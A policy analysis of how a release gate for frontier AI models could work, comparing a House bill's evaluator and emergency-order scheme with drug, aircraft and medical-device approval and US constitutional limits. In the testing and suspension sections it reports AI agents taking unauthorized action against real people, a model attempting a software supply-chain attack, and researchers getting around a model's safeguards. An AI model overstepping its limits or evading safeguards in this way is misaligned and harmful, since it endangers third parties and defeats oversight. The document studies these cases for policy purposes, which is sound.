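Heron's release on April 6 is lawful even if the IVO has never tested it. The January report covered the company's practices, and the bill doesn't require a new report for a new model. If the IVO decides on April 20 that the hole is serious but not an imminent danger, the supplemental report starts another round of replies. The developer answers by May 4, the IVO gives its opinion by May 11, and the developer sends its response to the Commerce Department by May 18. Customers could use Heron throughout the six weeks from April 6 to May 18.

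This is the basis of Sexton's objection. He correctly notes that the bill never requires an IVO or the government to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. The IVO would have access to the company all year, so a diligent one might well test Heron in March. The department could also demand an extra assessment at any time to look into a significant change in risk. But both would have to know that the release was coming, and the bill doesn't require the developer to tell them in advance.

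Supporters of the bill could answer that continuous access is more useful than one examination just before a release. An evaluator who sees a model during training has more time to find problems and can watch how the company uses it internally. But a bill could keep the continuous assessments and add one decision before each major release.

### The emergency order

If the IVO decides that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral and can act without one. An order from the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model by a developer in any of the three tiers.

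If the Secretary served a provisional order on April 24, it would take effect at once and expire by June 8, because provisional orders last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary served the order, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request.

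To keep Heron off the market for longer, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order. If issued on June 5, the order would last 90 days, until September 3. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but until one was issued, it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

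The word "imminent" may be less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster is not close. The hole in Heron's filters might qualify as soon as the company finished training the model, and the Secretary could then stop the release. A court might well read the definition more narrowly, because otherwise "imminent" would add very little.

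An order that comes after release is also less effective if people can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Heron's developer had released it this way, an order on April 24 could stop the company from distributing more copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded. A decision before release therefore matters much more for such models.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to improvised interventions like the one in June 2026. Sexton reports that the government used export controls on June 12 to force a worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had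 changed. Under the bill, officials would have to give their reasons, state what would end the order and accept an expiry date. They could still try to avoid these limits by claiming to act for another reason.

### The bill's prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The last action it records is the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. The bill will die if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would have to start the legislative process again under a new number.

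Even if a new version of the bill passed quickly, assessments would not soon follow. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first IVO at the end of that year, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. The emergency powers have no such delay, so for about two years the Secretary might be able to stop a model without any IVO to recommend doing so.

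### California's next steps

In September 2026, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved the deadline for the IVO criteria under SB 813 from January 2028 to May 2027. It also asked state officials, in consultation with outside experts, to consider tougher laws. These could include requiring large developers to let IVOs work on site, and a "kill switch" for frontier models that an IVO would check regularly.

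The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. By contrast, SB 813, which Newsom had signed ten weeks earlier, requires no testing.

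The shutdown power is meant as a last resort. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that it would apply when a company refuses to act to contain a system that has gone wrong. Heron's developer would therefore get the first chance to repair the filters. The summary requires testing before release but doesn't specify whether a model that failed could still be released. A bill based on the recommendations could allow or forbid this.

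California legislators introduced a package of AI bills on December 7. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists its aims as safety standards, stronger human oversight, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. One of the bills, the ASSURE Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). State officials could also halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). These early accounts don't mention any requirement that a developer obtain a favorable opinion from an auditor before releasing a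 model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override state rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

### Going to court first

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who lead the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, had proposed a different approach in their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It also relied on licensed IVOs, but an IVO that found an imminent threat, or a developer out of compliance, would have notified the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states. As Fathom explains, the attorneys general could then have asked a court for an injunction or penalties, depending on the violation.

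The main difference is whether a judge rules before or after the model is stopped. An attorney general seeking an injunction against Heron would have to persuade a judge first, and the company could presumably keep the model available in the meantime. Under the July bill, the Secretary would stop the model and a judge would review the decision later. That is faster, which matters if someone is already trying to exploit the hole in the filters, but it also gives a political appointee more power. Sexton worries that leaving the decision to the Secretary exposes it to politicization, and the treatment of Fable 5 makes that concern hard to dismiss.

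### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI published policy proposals in June 2026 that were far apart, according to a comparison by Fathom. Anthropic wanted government to be able to "block or deter" a model's release if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk. It also called for licensed evaluators and safeguards against opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator. OpenAI would have given government only an advisory role and let each developer hire its own auditor.

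They also disagreed about what the government should define. Anthropic would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, set the safety outcomes that a model must achieve. OpenAI would have it set only the audit method. Under OpenAI's approach, two auditors could use the same approved method on Heron, get the same results and still disagree about whether it was safe enough. Fathom prefers outcome standards for this reason, which is reasonable, though Fathom also has a stake in the licensed system that Anthropic's version resembles.

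Anthropic's proposal is the stronger of the two, but a power to block may not amount to a release gate. A gate would keep Heron inside the company during any delay, whereas if the government only had the power to block, the developer could release Heron unless officials acted in time.

Both companies' positions have since shifted. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These terms are much weaker than the June framework, and weaker than the FAA-style power Amodei had called for in July. Anthropic may have been looking for a version that could pass, but safety advocates complained that the bill also fell short of the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic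 conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The article says OpenAI supports only "parts of" the bill, so backing audits doesn't commit the company to letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend its models.

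### The European code and the Commission's powers

The European Union combines voluntary commitments on outside evaluation with strong public powers. Developers can use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, as well as running their own tests.

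The commitment has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests for a given risk if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a comparable model that has already gone through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The code suggests, for example, a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The second exception accommodates the shortage of evaluators, but it means Heron could reach the European market without an outside test.

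The developer also decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must report its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but it does not need the office's approval before release.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluator warned about Heron, the Commission could investigate and order the developer to take the model off the European market, but the warning alone would not block the release.

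## Government approval and private product certification as alternative models

The European Commission can order an AI model off the market, but only after finding something wrong with it. A release gate would instead require the developer to show beforehand that the model is fit for release. An audit opinion acts as a kind of gate for Larch's share sale, but it covers only the company's accounts. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and medical devices come much closer to what an AI release gate would have to do, because they judge the product itself on behalf of people who mostly can't check it.

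### How the FDA approves a drug

US law forbids a company to sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Under the original 1938 law, a company filed evidence that its drug was safe and could generally start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

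An AI law could require officials to approve each model before release, or it could let a developer release a model unless officials object within a set period. If that period were 30 days, an understaffed agency would approve many models by missing the deadline.

A drug company bears the burden of proof: it must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, as well as adequate safety tests. If the results are ambiguous, the drug stays off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the burden falls on the Secretary of Commerce, who must find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an emergency order. If testers disagreed about whether Heron's filters were good enough, a drug-style law would block the model's release, while the bill would probably allow it.

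Drug companies gather evidence in stages, giving a drug to more people only after a smaller group has tolerated it. Before the first human trial, a company submits its laboratory and animal results to the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. The second involves up to several hundred patients, and the third typically 300 to 3,000.

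A drug company runs and pays for its own clinical trials. FDA reviewers then examine the data, often redo the analysis, and may inspect the clinics. The agency aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review. It either approves the drug for particular uses, with a label that describes the risks, or sends a letter listing what is missing.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 will suffer it. Companies must therefore keep reporting problems after approval, and report serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. This reporting doesn't always expose a harm quickly. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans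 had taken it by then.

The staged approach would be fairly easy to copy for AI, because a developer can give a model to a few trusted organizations before everyone else. A developer that hosts its own model can also withdraw it within hours, which no drug company can do with pills already in people's homes. The evidence from drug trials would be harder to replicate, because a drug stays the same after approval and patients don't try to defeat its safety features. A trial of Heron with 3,000 ordinary users might reveal almost nothing about the one user in a million who wants to make a pathogen.

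### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing, for example, pays employees who act for the FAA when they confirm that a part or system meets the rules. The agency could not realistically hire enough engineers to check every detail of a modern aircraft, and the manufacturer's staff know the design best.

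The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

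Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual maneuvers at high speed, then extended the software to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. The panel thought the agency would probably have demanded a closer review if its engineers had known the details.

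The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who responded had perceived such pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some representatives also knew that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic, but they didn't tell the FAA.

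Delegation was not the only problem. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions, so keeping the work in government would not necessarily have protected it from the company's influence. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation defended the delegation system and recommended keeping it. Airlines had flown for decades with very few fatal accidents while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work.

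Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, and their managers cannot legally interfere with employees doing FAA work. Before the FAA delegates approval of certain new or unusual features, it must also check the assumptions about how pilots will respond to them.

An AI evaluator could easily face a version of the MCAS problem. Suppose it tests Heron in March, and in April the developer connects the model to laboratory software that can design DNA sequences. The evaluator's report would still be accurate about the March version, but it wouldn't cover the model's use with the new software. A release gate would need a rule on which changes require a new approval, and the developer's staff would need protection if they reported a change that management had played down.

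### Private certifiers for European medical devices

For medical devices, the European Union goes further and lets private organizations make the approval decision. National governments designate and supervise these certifiers, known as notified bodies. A manufacturer of a higher-risk device, such as a pacemaker, generally can't sell it in the EU until a notified body issues a certificate. This is probably the closest existing model for an IVO with the power to block a release.

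The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which was supposed to ensure that the factory used medical-grade silicone. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received the company's implants, and a British government review found them roughly twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

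TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the implant maker PIP between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It announced each one in advance and never examined the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff had hidden the unapproved gel before the visits. French officials discovered the gel in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

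The EU rules at the time did not routinely require any of the steps the certifier had skipped. It had checked a system on paper, as Heron's compliance auditor did. Comparing how much silicone PIP bought with how much it used might have exposed the fraud.

The FDA had examined PIP more closely in 2000, when it sent an inspector to the company's factory and then warned the company about at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. This is suggestive evidence in favor of government inspectors, but the FDA was looking at saline implants, a different product.

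In 2013, after the scandal, the European Commission recommended that certifiers make unannounced visits and test product samples. A new regulation, which mostly took effect in 2021, made both compulsory and required at least one unannounced audit every five years. It also made certifiers requalify under stricter standards, with Commission experts joining national officials to assess them. For some of the riskiest implants, a panel of outside experts can review the certifier's assessment of the clinical evidence.

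These changes were sensible, but they created a shortage of certifiers. Too few qualified in time to reassess the devices already on the market, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many devices from 2024 to 2027 or 2028. An AI law that required a certificate from a strictly licensed evaluator could cause the same kind of shortage, and a much shorter delay could be a problem. Hospitals could keep using old devices while they waited, but a model might no longer be at the frontier after its developer had waited six months for an evaluator.

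### How the US government tests AI models

The US government already tests frontier models before release, but only with the developer's consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to provide models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, which summarizes an official announcement. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that developers never released. The companies often remove or weaken a model's safeguards for these tests so evaluators can see what it could do if someone bypassed them. Experts from several agencies take part.

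President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second voluntary process, mainly for cybersecurity. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defense agency to design the process within 60 days. The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order doesn't name CAISI, though officials must consult its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

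This process does not require a favorable result, and the order prohibits using it to create a mandatory license. A developer could give the NSA access to Heron, be told that the filters were inadequate, and release the model anyway.

The process is also much less open than drug approval. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on August 4 that companies were still reviewing a draft and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, since developers could train a model to do well on them and foreign governments could learn what worries the NSA. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing how the process works or what happens when a model does badly.

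CAISI's budget is small for the work lawmakers want it to do. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more NIST funding, put CAISI's allocation in the previous year's budget at $10 million. In a presentation, NIST put current spending at $11 million and proposed $28 million for fiscal 2027. Sexton gives a figure of $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. On any of these figures, CAISI would struggle to examine every major release in depth. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported.

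### What the UK institute learned about GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and AISI reports studying more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. It is a research organization inside a government department. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, sometimes jointly with CAISI, and has no power to block a release.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, shows what this kind of tester can do. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each OpenAI model had to break in without human help. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber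 test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's capability. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78 percent, and the runs were independent, the chance of such a streak would be under 5 percent. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's label for a very high level of cyber capability.

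The test conditions limit what else we can conclude from the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. The results therefore don't show how likely a member of the public would be to get the same help from the released product.

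A drug regulator would have to answer that second question before allowing the sale. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the public report came out about two weeks after that. OpenAI may well have seen the findings in time to use them, but it was still the company that decided whether to launch.

Government testers can also make serious mistakes. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later tightened its security and published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. A law requiring more tests of dangerous capabilities would need safety rules for the testers.

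### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time, and it did so without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

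Officials knew about Fable before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

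Relations were already bad, though. The two sides had fought over military use of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over which foreign organizations could use Mythos. It cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

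The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An administration official said the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company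 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public defense of the order. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner had found a real weakness and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also denied any connection with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. Another official told Politico, as relayed by IAPP, that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort," after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that China could get access to the model or copy it.

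Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also used Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

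On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. Banning one model makes little sense if criminals can get the same help from other models. But officials may have had classified information, and Anthropic did build a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It could perhaps have offered to pause Fable while building the filter.

The legal basis was weaker still. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and in three earlier opinions it had advised companies that using software through the cloud generally did not count as one. The firm accepted that the danger to national security had some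 factual basis, but found no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreign person worldwide. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

The government relaxed the controls on June 26, allowing some trusted US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew them entirely on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the wrong people would obtain the models. DW reported that in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick also listed commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks. Sexton's complaint that officials never explained the reversal is therefore a little too strong, but they published no standard that another company could use to avoid similar controls.

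In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler denied the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk. When asked who had done the analysis, he cited CAISI. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified the suspension.

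Kessler also said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the June order. This makes the process considerably less voluntary than it is on paper. A developer that declines to give the NSA 30 days with Heron can still lawfully release it, but has to consider that it might then receive an export-control letter.

### Should the evaluator be public or private?

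Private evaluators ought to be faster than government ones, but speed also depends on funding for preparation and on how many evaluators qualify. Sexton points out that developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years. The UK institute, however, needed only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra, because it had already spent five months building the network. Europe has a backlog of medical devices because too few private certifiers qualify.

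Neither government nor private evaluators have a clear lead in expertise. Irregular, a private security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks and also found it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model's average success rate on one set of multistep attacks was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol. But Astra failed every problem in the hardest category of another test, despite its perfect score in the British simulation, which is a good reason to want more than one evaluator. AISI also relied on a private firm to help build its network.

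Government agencies have better access to classified information than private evaluators do. A private evaluator can measure whether Heron helps someone attack a power grid, but may not know that a foreign intelligence service is already looking for that kind of help, while the NSA might. Private staff can get security clearances, but an agency can use classified information in a decision much more easily.

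The strongest argument for a government evaluator is that it can combine this information with legal authority and doesn't need the developer's business. It also answers to elected officials, which matters when someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear. The danger is that those officials will use the power for other purposes. The Fable episode makes that easy to imagine, even if Sacks was right that the earlier disputes played no part.

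Procedure can limit this danger. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let people of all ages buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The agency's scientists had already set out their reasons, and in 2013 a federal judge relied heavily on that record in finding the secretary's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. Fable's developer and customers had no comparable record to take to court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not even published the order.

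The best argument for private evaluators is that no single official would control all of them. They can compete for specialists, develop different methods and expand without waiting for Congress. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for the largest developers. *Required Evaluations* (2024), published by the Commerce Department's NTIA, records a business group's estimate that an AI audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even if a thorough evaluation of a frontier model cost 20 times as much, a company that spends billions on AI could afford it. But evaluators that depend on developers for fees have a different political problem, and the PIP case shows how little a private certifier may check when the rules don't require more.

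Lawmakers could divide the work as drug regulation does, with private organizations producing much of the evidence and a public agency making the decision. This seems better than giving either side the whole job, as long as the agency publishes its criteria, gives reasons and has enough experts to challenge the evidence it receives. Having enough experts is the hardest of these conditions to meet. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made the FAA look more closely at certain novel features before delegating their approval. Most of what matters in a new frontier model may be novel, in which case the agency could safely delegate very little.

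## Whether US law lets a private evaluator block a release

Having private evaluators gather the evidence and a public agency make the decision is also the safest arrangement legally. The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give private bodies, and a law that let an evaluator block Heron's release on its own authority would probably exceed those limits. An agency could probably block the release on the evaluator's advice, though the developer might still argue that the law violated its freedom of speech. No US law yet makes a developer wait for a private evaluator's approval, so no court has ruled on one, and these predictions rest on cases about coal prices, film censorship and horse racing.

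### Private bodies with public power

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down a year later in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* in 1940.

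*The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the current rule to these two cases. The rule allows a private body to help the government as long as it works under an agency with authority over it.

The Court confirmed the rule in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private nonprofit to help calculate how much phone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Court ruled 6–3 for the FCC, according to Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future*. The Court found it enough that the figures needed the agency's consent to take effect, "regardless of how freely given."

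An AI law could therefore satisfy this rule without providing much real oversight. It would probably be constitutional even if the agency adopted every recommendation from evaluators after a quick glance, so that the evaluators made the decisions in practice.

Congress must also limit the agency's own power by giving it a guiding standard. This requirement is rarely a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a standard only twice, both times in 1935, and it has upheld standards as loose as "fair and equitable" prices. The FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, would very likely be upheld.

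### Racehorses, stockbrokers and auditors

The most relevant current dispute is about horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the law in 2022 because the FTC could not question the Authority's policy choices. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to second-guess the rule. Congress then let the FTC change any of the Authority's rules, and the court accepted that part of the law.

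The court still rejected the Authority's enforcement powers. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) objected that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a fine later, but the fine normally took effect at once, and the person might settle before any review. Duncan compared this to letting car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the tickets. The Authority's website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

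The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025, when it upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* against a claim that every possible use of it was invalid. The court relied on the FTC's power to review penalties afresh and to write rules restricting how the Authority enforced the law. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2026 that parties in both cases, including the US government, had asked the Supreme Court to step in. The government wants the Fifth Circuit's ruling reversed.

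Stockbrokers have had a private regulator for much longer. Courts have upheld FINRA's role because the SEC has the final say on its proposed rules and enforcement actions, as Reuters' *US Supreme Court lets thoroughbred racing authority continue to oversee tracks* explains. But the timing of the SEC's review also matters. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business immediately, so a later victory at the SEC might not have saved it.

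The Alpine ruling was preliminary, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an AI evaluator a binding veto. An evaluator that refused to approve Heron would also shut a company out of a market before any public official had made a decision. A successful appeal to an agency might also come too late to help the developer.

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, avoided this objection because it is private only in name. The SEC appoints its members, and both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court instead found that the board's members were too hard to fire. The SEC could remove them only for good cause, and everyone in the case accepted that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause too. The Court struck down the board members' protection from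 removal and let the board continue. Congress could create a similar board for AI, but it would be a public body whose members the SEC or another agency could dismiss at will.

Supporters of a private veto can reasonably reply that federal law already has something like one. Since 1933, a company has generally needed a private accountant's opinion to sell its shares to the public. In 2021, the Fifth Circuit upheld a federal rule that required private actuaries to certify certain Medicaid payment rates.

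These examples help the case for a private evaluator's veto, but both leave the government more control than a pure veto would. The SEC can set accounting rules and waive some requirements, and Larch can look for another auditor. In the Medicaid case, federal officials still had to approve the contracts that used the certified rates. An AI law would be easier to defend in court if a federal agency approved the evaluators' standards and could quickly overrule a refusal. It would be easier still to defend if the refusal had no legal effect until the agency adopted it.

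The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, should pass this test because an IVO can only refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce. Its weakest point is probably the IVO's broad right of access to the developer, which resembles the investigative power that troubled the Fifth Circuit. But if Heron's developer refused access, the IVO could not enforce that right itself, and a federal or participating state attorney general would have to go to court.

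### Is a model speech?

A developer could also argue that releasing a model is a form of publishing, because the weights are information, the model's answers are mostly text, and users have a right to receive both. Requiring approval before release would then be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

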